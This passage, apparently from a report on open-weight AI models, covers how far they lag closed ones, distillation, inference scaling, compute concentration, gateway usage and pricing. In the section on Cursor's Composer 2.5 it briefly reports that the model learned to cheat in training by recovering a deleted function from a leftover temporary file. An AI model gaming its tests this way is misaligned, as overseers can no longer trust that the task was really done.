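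The larger model that set the standard for chat was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that was not the strongest of its time and is easier to match than GPT-5. The averages also give a lot of weight to graduate-level exam questions, which are harder than most of what people ask, so a small model could well handle a larger share of ordinary chat than its average.

The trend is probably more important than any one figure. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the best local models available in 2023 could handle 23.2% of the questions, and those available in 2025 could handle 71.3%. The models they tested are now more than a year old, and Qwen has since released several better generations. For many people, a local model is now a real alternative to a chatbot for single questions, and local models improve every year on the same hardware. But people ask for more as models get better. Someone used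 to having an agent spend an afternoon building a website will expect more from a small model than an answer to a question about HTML.

Users who accept last year's level of capability also save money. On tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

### Why the gap stays short

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle that explains how companies with much less money keep matching the leaders a few months later. A leading lab makes a discovery, trains a model with it and sells access. Rivals can then see that the idea works, which is often the most expensive thing to find out. They study the product, work out roughly how the lab did it and copy the method. Researchers also publish a good deal of this knowledge.

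Distilling a competitor's model may shorten the cycle further. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks through the competitor's ordinary paid service, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It pays for the tokens and the training, but not for the research that made the answers good. Distillation is common and legal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using the output to build a competing model.

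In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Chinese officials defended the technique as standard practice (Reuters, November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

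The main question is how much less capable the Chinese models would be without distillation, which is hard to answer because outsiders can't see the training data. Amazon's Ergo lags about twice as long as Moonshot's Kimi. That would make sense if distillation helped a great deal and an American company had more to fear from breaking its rivals' terms. It could just as well mean that Moonshot is better at building models than Amazon.

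GLM-5.3 is a small piece of evidence on the other side. It came close to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within about five months, and Z.ai is unlikely to have collected that model's answers on a large scale because Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. But Z.ai could have used answers from GPT-5.5, which was on sale and nearly as good at hacking, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

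The safest reading seems to be that distillation is "one factor among several." It can help a follower come close to the leader, but only if the leader sells access to its model's answers. If distillation is as important as the American official believes, the gap would widen once the leading labs stopped selling access to their best models. It could also widen simply because open-weight developers stopped publishing theirs.

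### Models that nobody else can use

All of these lags compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can buy. Raschka and Epoch both acknowledge that the leading labs have stronger models they haven't yet released. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5.

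If the labs' current models are also about 114 days old on release, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails what Anthropic's own staff can use by about 207 days, or nearly seven months, rather than 93 days. By METR's doubling time, the tasks it can complete would then be shorter by a factor of almost four, rather than 1.8. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because Moonshot also has its models for a while before it publishes them.

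Sometimes a lab chooses who gets the stronger model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to trusted cyber defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had "now arrived" with GLM-5.3. Epoch's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so "similarly" may be a slight overstatement. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3.

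For those five months, an organisation needed Anthropic's invitation to use the best hacking model in the world, and no downloadable model matched it. This is a very clear case of a capability staying with an elite. The restriction was deliberate, and the reason for it was reasonable, since attackers had to wait too. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to repair their systems before anyone can download a comparable model without safeguards.

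## What extra computing power adds to the same weights

Suppose two people download the same open-weight model. One asks it a question and takes the first answer. The other lets it reason for an hour, runs it a hundred times and keeps the best result, or trains it further on company records. The second person can do much more with the same download. Researchers call it "inference scaling" when a finished model does more computing on each task to improve its results.

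### Longer reasoning

The simplest way to use more computing power is to let the model reason for longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has low, medium and max settings for this (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) cites an estimate that using 10 times as much inference on a task can help as much as using 3 to 10 times as much computing power in pre-training. The gains often level off once inference has grown by a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand.

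The gains from extra computing power sometimes level off much sooner. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 on 12 hard technical tasks, most with a 12-hour limit. On one of them, writing a program that classifies the nodes of a network, about 100 agents working separately averaged 52.0 points out of 100 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on only one task, though, and agents given only six hours might have used the time differently.

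### Many attempts at one problem

Another option is to run the same model many times on a problem and keep the best result. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, a single run averages 5.4, the better of two averages 7.1, and the best of all five is 9.

When scores roughly follow a bell curve, Wang and colleagues estimate the benefit with a short formula:

expected best score = average score + standard deviation × a

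The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary from run to run. The value of *a* depends only on the number of attempts, and is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On the network task, the average score was 52.1 and the standard deviation was 11.8, so the formula predicts 70.3 for the best of ten attempts and 81.7 for the best of a hundred. The measured best scores were 69.1 and 81.5. The first nine extra attempts added 17 points, and the next ninety added 12.

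Generating many attempts and keeping the best one requires an easy way to tell which is best. A computer can check a proof or time a program, but there is no automatic test for choosing the best of a hundred legal letters. *AgentFugue* (2026) tested copies of a smaller open-weight Qwen model on difficult web searches and found that the attempts included the right answer more often than the selection software picked it.

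### Teams of agents

Agents can also work on a problem together. Wang and colleagues put agents in teams of ten and let them post notes on a shared forum, with no assigned roles. The agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it scored, and they often built on each other's solutions. The table gives the results for four of the 12 tasks:

| Task | One agent (average) | Best of 100 agents | One team of ten (average) | Best of ten teams of ten |
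|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network classification (out of 100) | 52.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Formal maths proofs (out of 100) | 3.5 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Attacking a browser (out of 16) | 3.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Placing adverts on a grid (out of 100) | 62.0 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

A hundred agents use about the same computing power whether they work alone or in ten teams. Averaged over all 12 tasks, the teams scored 27% higher. Teamwork helped most with the proofs, where lone agents rarely made much progress, and hardly at all with the adverts, where ten lone agents already came close to the best score any method reached.

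Larger teams can do worse. Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and each time it scored lower than the best of ten teams of ten, probably because its members copied each other and settled on one approach too early. Giving the team a manager also hurt performance, because the workers had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the manager.

Other studies are less favourable to teams. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team that had assigned roles, such as a planner, and found no significant difference when both made the same number of calls to the model. Even with two to three times the computing power, the team only matched the single agent. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web software used the fewest tokens per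 agent at about eight agents. In *AgentFugue*, each agent's results stopped improving at about five agents. Teams seem to help when the members share what they find and a computer can score the results, and the best size is usually small.

Under those conditions, computing power can partly make up for a weaker model. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents running OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen teams that cost as much as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents did better on four of eight tasks.

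Few people have the hardware to run a hundred agents at once. Wang and colleagues ran about ten agents on every four of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, so a hundred would need 40 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, running them for 12 hours would cost $1,440. Someone with one gaming card might run one agent at a time, and even if it worked as fast as the agents in the study, a hundred 12-hour runs would take 50 days. Ten six-hour runs would take two and a half days. On the network task, ten runs would bring more than half the improvement of a hundred.

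### Tasks per day on a home budget and a company's

Artificial Analysis calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs an average of $2.11 per task on its main set of ten tests, which includes office work, coding and physics problems. The table uses that price to compare a person who spends as much as a chatbot subscription costs with a firm that spends $200 a month on each of its 10,000 employees:

| User | Budget per day | Tasks per day |
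|---|---|---|
| Person spending $20 a month | $0.66 | 0.3 |
| Person spending $200 a month | $6.58 | 3 |
| Firm spending $2 million a month | $65,750 | 31,000 |

The firm has no more to spend per employee than the second person, but it can concentrate its money on one problem. A hundred attempts at a single task cost $211, which would use up the person's budget for the month but only about 0.3% of the firm's budget for a day. Moonshot also offers a version that runs two to three times as fast for twice the price.

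Running K3.1 Pro at home does not avoid this. If half of the $2.11 pays for output tokens at $10 per million, an average task takes about 105,000 of them. The twelve linked desktops that can just hold the model cost $41,000 and, at 2 tokens per second, would need about 15 hours per task, or fewer than two tasks a day. A small model running at 30 tokens per second could generate as many tokens in an hour and attempt about 24 tasks a day, ignoring the time it takes to read input. It would fail more of them, but each extra attempt would cost only electricity.

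### Further training on one's own data

Anyone with the weights can also change them, and some companies build products this way. The best-documented case is Cursor, a coding-tool company. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor first gave the model more pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, which means having the model attempt many coding tasks and adjusting the weights to favour the attempts that worked.

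Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi weights, but Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks and improved its training methods. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real software in several programming languages, Composer 2 solved 73.7% of the problems. Composer 2.5 solved 79.8%, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, placing it between the closed models GPT-5.5 (77.8%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (80.5%). On Terminal-Bench the score rose from 61.7% to 69.3%, level with Opus 4.7 but far below GPT-5.5's 82.7%. Further training on the same weights produced these gains, but the scores don't separate the effect of extra computing power from that of better training methods.

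The data took a good deal of work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes deleting a feature from a working program, asking the model to rebuild it and scoring the result with the program's own tests. The model learned to cheat, in one case by recovering a deleted function's definition from a leftover temporary file, and Cursor's staff needed monitoring tools to catch it. They also had to build software to run training across many machines, and tests that drew on their own engineers' work.

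Cursor used Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips. Kimi K2.5's weights alone take about a terabyte of memory at 8 bits, 32 times what the best gaming card has. Training needs several times more.

Someone with one graphics card can train only small models in full. Common training methods store four numbers for each parameter: the weight, its latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. At 16 bits each, they take 8 bytes per parameter, so 4 billion parameters fill a 32 GB card. Hobbyists usually adapt larger models with QLoRA, a method that stores the original weights at 4 bits, leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers alongside them. The 17 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B would leave some room for this training on a 24 GB card.

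With a few hundred or a few thousand good examples, QLoRA can teach a model a house style, a report format or the vocabulary of a trade, which is useful to a small business. Matching what Cursor did is much harder, because reinforcement learning needs a huge number of long attempts and a single card can run only a few at a time.

Cursor also updates Composer several times a day based on how users respond to the model's work, which no individual could do. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, predicts that training on real use will be the first area where closed labs clearly pull ahead on capability.

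Cursor is moving away from open weights. It is training its next, larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, using ten times as much total computing power. The product is now called Grok Build. Moonshot's weights let Cursor compete with closed models without paying for a full training run, but Cursor decided it needed far more computing power for its next model.

### Who has the computing power

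Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data miss some chips, so the exact share is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and mostly rent it from such companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much each leading developer actually used in December 2025, counted in the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

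| Developer | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers, companies hosting open-weight models, and uses such as choosing what people see on social media. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing faster than the industry's. If two companies with 20% of the total quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% in about two and a half years.

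Their spending has grown at a similar pace. In November 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's average daily spending that quarter would buy about 50 million Kimi K3.1 Pro tasks at $2.11 each, though much of the money goes to training models and serving customers.

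Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company told investors that computing power bought at short notice costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. A small company that rents chips for a month can't sign one.

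Computing power is in short supply for everyone. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and still couldn't meet demand. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the number of tokens the world can produce grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, which Mantell and Stewart call a possible "compute crunch". Hourly prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If that continues, a hundred attempts at a problem may stay expensive even as the models improve.

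### Does inference scaling make open weights matter less?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord argued that developers were gaining less from larger pre-training runs and more from having models do extra work on each request. If most of a model's ability came from that extra work, a free copy of the weights would save the user only a small part of the cost. Open-weight models would then bring fewer benefits and fewer risks than equally capable models that didn't need the extra work. Ord first wrote that this would lower the importance of open-weight models, then in October softened the wording to "somewhat lower".

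It would also make access less equal. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a homeless person drink the same Coke, and argued that this would no longer be true of AI. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the tier that used the most inference.

Ord also saw effects in the other direction. Someone who wants only a few excellent answers, such as someone trying to make a biological weapon, could use a lot of inference on a weaker model, so more models would become dangerous. Regulators who choose which models to control based on training compute could miss these weaker models. And since inference doesn't need one giant data centre, smaller companies might find it easier to compete.

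Wang and colleagues' results largely support the view that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. With lone agents, 20 attempts brought 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 did, depending on the task. Most useful tasks may not need much computing power anyway. A small model on a laptop can already answer about half of the single questions people ask, and a hundred attempts at fixing an email would waste money. Interconnects expects open-weight models to do especially well in repetitive business tasks, where a cheap model that works is enough.

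But diminishing returns don't remove the advantage of having more computing power. The benefit of adding agents to a team was still growing at 100 agents, and on the formal proofs, more computing power made the difference between 19 points and 55. A wealthy user gains most on hard problems with checkable answers, such as finding security flaws and speeding up software.

The same experiments are evidence against the idea that weights matter less. When Wang and colleagues switched to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, lone agents with enough attempts scored the maximum 16 points on the browser attack, while the best of ten Qwen teams had scored 7. On the network task, teams no longer had an advantage over lone agents. Better weights improved results on the browser task more than using a hundred agents with the weaker model did, and everyone who can run or rent the stronger model gets that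 improvement immediately.

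## Who buys hosted open-weight models

Most people and firms that want a strong open-weight model rent it by the token. Some of the best evidence on who does this comes from gateways, services that connect a developer's software to hundreds of models through one account. Because a gateway carries both open-weight and closed models, its operator can compare each group's share of tokens (the text processed) with its share of spending.

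### From a third of tokens to three-quarters

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a gateway with over 300 models and millions of users. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, could see each request's model and length but not its text. Open-weight models averaged about 27% of weekly tokens over the year to November 2025, rising to about a third by the end. Chinese models made up about half of that 27%, though their share of all tokens had been as low as 1.2% in late 2024.

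Nagle, of MIT and the Linux Foundation, and Yue, of Georgia Tech, also used OpenRouter's data in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They found that closed models accounted for 80% of tokens on average and over 95% of revenue, although they cost about six times as much per token. The remaining 20% for open-weight models is a little less than in the other study, perhaps because Nagle and Yue covered different months and looked only at paid use.

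According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), the share of tokens processed by open-weight models rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the last full week of November 2026. Use of closed models also grew, because total traffic rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens a week. Closed models processed about 15 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while open-weight models processed more than 100 times as many.

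The web-hosting company Vercel runs its own gateway and publishes a monthly index of what customers use. The April and June figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the July figures from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

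| Month in 2026 | Open weights' share of tokens | Open weights' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The token share hit a daily record of 62% on August 22, and in October heise online (2026) reported that Vercel's index had passed 70% for the first time.

The true open-weight shares on Vercel are probably even higher. At least in the summer, the company counted tokens as open-weight only if they went to one of four Chinese developers serving their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It didn't count requests to Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss, or requests to Moonshot's Kimi through another host.

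The shares could also fall as quickly as they rose. Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most of the gateway's traffic runs on models less than two months old. On OpenRouter, weekly token use of a model from the Chinese company Tencent fell 65% in one week in early December.

### What the gateways miss

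Gateways handle a small part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimated that their OpenRouter data covered just under 1% of spending on hosted language models. People choose a gateway to compare models and switch between them, so its customers are unusually likely to try a cheap newcomer. The data leave out ChatGPT subscribers and firms that buy directly from Anthropic. Readers on Hacker News pointed out that people who have AI write most of their code usually find a subscription cheaper than buying tokens, so they are missing too.

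Gateway data also misses a lot of open-weight use. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites the hosting company Fireworks as serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That is about 280 trillion a week, more than all of OpenRouter's traffic three months later. Fireworks also says that over 95% of its traffic comes from models its customers have specialised with their own data. These figures are the company's own, but if they are even roughly right, much of the business use of open-weight models doesn't go through a gateway.

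The figures for business customers as a whole are very different. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on corporate AI spending, puts open models at 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Anthropic received 55% of companies' AI spending through APIs, and OpenAI received 31%. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has an interest in both sides of the comparison.

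Ramp is an American company that handles other firms' spending. Among businesses on Ramp that spent money on AI in July 2026, 6.1% paid a model-serving platform, the kind of company that hosts open-weight models, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). That was up from 4.5% in January. Ramp put Anthropic's share among businesses at 43.5% and OpenAI's at 39.7%, and its economist found that the growth of open models hadn't yet reduced spending on either company.

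Ramp's 6.1% probably understates how many firms use open weights, because it could miss those that rent the models from a big cloud company or unknowingly buy software that runs on one. But Vercel's data also suggest that there are few buyers. In June, open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, while only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production. So a fairly small number of heavy users seems to account for most of that volume.

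Heavy users also use more models. Constellation Research reports that Vercel customers making 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly used one model on average, while those making over 10 million used 35. A customer needs staff and a reason to care about cost to work out which of 35 models is good enough for each job.

### Why so many tokens bring in so little money

Token share and spend share differ because closed tokens cost more. If T is open weights' share of tokens and R is the number of times more an average closed token costs, then:

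open weights' spend share = T ÷ (T + (1 − T) × R)

Vaughan-Nichols calculated from Vercel's August figures that customers spent about 7.8 times as much per token on closed models as on open-weight ones. At that ratio, open-weight models would need about 89% of all tokens to receive half of spending. On OpenRouter in November, closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending on less than a quarter of tokens, or about 10 times as much per token as open-weight models.

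Part of the difference comes from price competition among hosts, which closed models mostly lack, and part comes from the mix of models used. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed that the newest version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model for high-volume work, processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, came seventh with about 5 trillion. Most open-weight tokens therefore go through models well below the best open-weight level, and even further below the frontier.

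Developers of stronger open-weight models can charge more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 earned more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek in July, and Vercel attributes the whole rise in open-weight models' share of spending that month to the two companies' latest models. DeepSeek had a quarter of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, but its share of spending barely moved. Nolan cites a report that DeepSeek's revenue from all its business was only about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026.

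The other big reason is agents, which accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 54% of its spending. An agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person, and agents averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6. If each turn is one request, an agent's conversation uses about 9.7 million tokens, roughly 460 times the 21,000 in a person's.

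Nearly all of an agent's tokens are input, and much of that input is already in the host's cache. Cached input costs customers about an eighth as much as new input and a twenty-eighth as much as output. In one week of November, OpenRouter's agent users paid an average of 12 cents per million tokens, while its human users paid 41 cents. In January, agent users had paid more than human users.

Token share is therefore a poor guide to how many people use open-weight models, or even to how much work the models do. Spend share is also flawed, because Vercel values every request at the developer's list price. If closed developers give large customers discounts, Vercel's figures overstate what those customers pay.

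### Which jobs go to open weights

Customers seem to choose models based on how serious a mistake would be. In coding, the largest use on Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. In June, Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, on app building and on back-office agents. Constellation Research suggests that a company might use a frontier model for complex reasoning and an open one for repetitive agent steps or sorting documents.

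Consumer apps moved quickly too. In a single month, Google's share of the tokens that personal-assistant apps used on Vercel fell by more than half, and DeepSeek's more than tripled. The people using those assistants probably noticed little when a developer changed a setting and switched them to an open-weight model. Users like these may be the largest group of ordinary people whom hosted open weights reach, but they have no more control than before, because the developer can switch the model again at any time.

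Role-play users did choose open-weight models, at least in 2025. According to *2025 AI Ecosystem*, a summary of the study by Aubakirova and colleagues, creative role-play made up over half of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, with programming close behind. A Hacker News commenter noted that the study attributed this to the models' looser content filters and more creative answers. Another commenter found role-play services such as janitor.ai and SillyTavern among the apps that used OpenRouter's free models.

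Aubakirova and colleagues' role-play category covers adult content as well as games and fictional dialogue. The role-play figure comes from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, which OpenRouter takes only from customers who agree to share data in return for a discount. These customers probably care more about price than the average customer, and may be more likely to use cheap models for fun.

Role-play must also have shrunk as a share of the total since then, because agents now produce 79% of OpenRouter's tokens. Even if all the rest were role-play on open-weight models, it would make up only about a quarter of open-weight tokens. This assumes OpenRouter's software labels role-play as human use, which it might not always do when an app has thousands of users behind one account.

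Large firms tend to adapt open-weight models to build their own. Thomson Reuters built Thomson-1 by adapting Alibaba's Qwen, and uses it for document-review work that it previously gave to Claude. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built its Harvey Tenet model by further training Kimi K3, and reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey had earlier built its product on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As with Cursor, free weights let these companies compete with much richer ones, and make other businesses less dependent on the AI companies. But Harvey and Thomson Reuters are well-funded companies selling to professionals, so this mostly shifts capability from one elite to another.

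### An estimate of $25 billion in missed savings

Before the 2026 surge, Nagle and Yue tried to estimate how much money customers wasted by preferring closed models. They identified closed models that scored worse on benchmarks and cost more than some open model, then simulated what would happen if every user of those closed models switched.

On OpenRouter alone, customers would have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of the platform's revenue. Nagle and Yue then applied these percentages to three estimates of the whole market:

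| Basis of the estimate | Size of the market in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures' survey | $35.1 billion |
| Google's published token volumes | $42.7 billion |
| OpenAI's estimated API revenue | $60.4 billion |

Multiplying the smallest market estimate by the smallest percentage gives about $20 billion a year, and multiplying the largest by the largest gives about $48 billion. The paper's preferred figure is $24.8 billion, or about 71% of Menlo's $35.1 billion market estimate.

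This figure depends on strong assumptions, above all that benchmark scores and prices capture everything a customer cares about. Open models cost about 84% less per token on average. If each switch saved that much, cutting total spending by 71% would mean moving about five-sixths of all the money spent on OpenRouter to open models. Most of the spending would therefore have gone to closed models that were worse value in every respect, which is hard to believe of customers who had chosen a service built for switching. More likely, they saw something in the closed models that the benchmarks missed, such as reliability on long tasks.

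Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models might explain the customers' choice, but say that their data can't separate these explanations. They don't claim that the customers were irrational. A bank that rejects a Chinese model for legal reasons, for example, isn't wasting money in any ordinary sense.

The estimate also assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble everyone else's, and that prices would stay the same after a huge shift in demand. With AI chips scarce, hosts could hardly have served most of the market at 2025 prices. But the estimate leaves out some benefits of open weights, including what firms gain by training the models further and what researchers learn from them. The $24.8 billion is best read as an upper limit on the savings from cheaper tokens alone, given Menlo's estimate of the market.

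Closed models' share of spending on OpenRouter fell from over 95% in Nagle and Yue's data to just under 75% in November 2026, which suggests that some of the savings were real. OpenRouter says that only a few developers had models good enough for agents at the start of the year, and that open-weight models then caught up. Customers who had seemed stubborn in 2025 may have been waiting for open models that were good enough for their needs.

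### Do closed models get cheaper too?

In theory, open weights should also help people who never use them. If customers can switch to a much cheaper open-weight model, companies that sell closed models have to charge less or offer more. This would matter a lot for the spread of AI, since far more people use closed chatbots than open-weight models.

Average token prices have fallen. According to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026), American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from $1.15 in March. The average price on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July. It fell another 23.2% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

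But an average price can fall because customers switch to cheaper models, without any model getting cheaper. Vercel found that the average price in July would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. Ramp's figures probably reflect some of the same switching, since frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. Customers who stayed with one closed model saved nothing from this switching.

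Competition from open-weight models did not quickly lower prices at the top, which even rose for a while. In June, as open weights approached a third of Vercel's tokens, closed frontier models became about 12% more expensive per token. Z.ai had just released GLM-5.2 for long agent tasks, at around a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8, and Kimi K3 followed in July. Yet Anthropic's average token went from 3.4 times the price of other developers' tokens in June to 4.4 times in July. Part of the increase came from the return of the expensive Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had suspended for three weeks because of American export controls, and part presumably came from other developers' customers moving to cheap models.

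Closed developers rarely change a model's list price. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked 421 paid models daily from August 22 to November 19 and counted 732 price changes, 709 of them for open-weight models. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones. Open-weight prices rose as well as fell, and about four in ten changes returned to an earlier price.

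*Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of 358 models, found that closed models typically cost 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones, with a plausible range of 3.8 to 9.1. It found no measurable change in this ratio since 2023.

Open weights could still have an effect despite this evidence. Closed developers can respond by releasing a cheaper model instead of cutting the price of an old one. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, accounted for 85% of the tokens that OpenAI added on Vercel in July. The price gap would also stay steady if competition pushed open and closed prices down together. And list prices don't account for quality, so a customer who pays the same for a much better model has still gained.

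It is hard to tell how much open weights lower the prices of closed models, because closed developers also compete with each other, and better chips and algorithms would lower their costs anyway. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, argues that Claude Fable 5 had reached the limit of what the market would pay, because it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Customers were refusing to pay for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough, but the cheaper one was often another closed model. Isolating the effect of open weights would take something like comparing closed prices before and after a strong open release, for jobs that the new model could do and jobs that it couldn't. Anthropic's prices in June and July allow a rough version of that test, and they show no sign of a quick effect. In 2026, the savings went mainly to customers who were willing to switch.

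## Who runs models on their own machines

Gateway figures leave out everyone who runs a model on a laptop or an office server. No census of these people exists. Researchers have instead counted downloads, scanned the internet for computers running local AI software, read posts on a forum and surveyed developers. Each method misses a large part of the group.

### What gateway data leave out

In the OpenRouter study by Aubakirova and colleagues, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. Mozilla.ai, the AI company from the maker of the Firefox browser, objects to this finding in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*. Models of that size can run on an ordinary computer, and OpenRouter's data leave out anything run there. Small models could be losing share on the OpenRouter gateway while spreading on laptops.

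The objection is correct, since someone whose laptop can run a 4-billion-parameter model has little reason to pay a gateway for it. But the post has no count of local use either. It calls it "highly probable" that people use small models on their own devices for jobs such as translation, and recommends Mozilla.ai's own product for tracking such use. The decline on OpenRouter also fits another explanation, that hosted prices fell so far that customers could afford a bigger model.

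### What counts as a download

Hugging Face download counts are the obvious place to look for local users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request to the servers that hold the model files. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* explains that the site counts requests for a few designated files, such as a model's configuration file, so that a model split into many pieces counts only once. The site also counts requests that only ask for information about a file, so a "download" may not transfer any weights.

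Software makes many of these requests. Programmers often set up automatic tests that fetch a model whenever the code changes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for serving models. Its tests keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model with 125 million parameters that few people use for anything else.

Friedman's figures suggest that this effect is large. The 3,000 most popular models received 2.81 billion downloads in the 30 days before July 9, 2026. The site had 13 million users at the end of 2025, according to Hugging Face's spring report (2026), which would make about 216 downloads per user in those 30 days. The most popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, received 255 million downloads, or about 100 per second.

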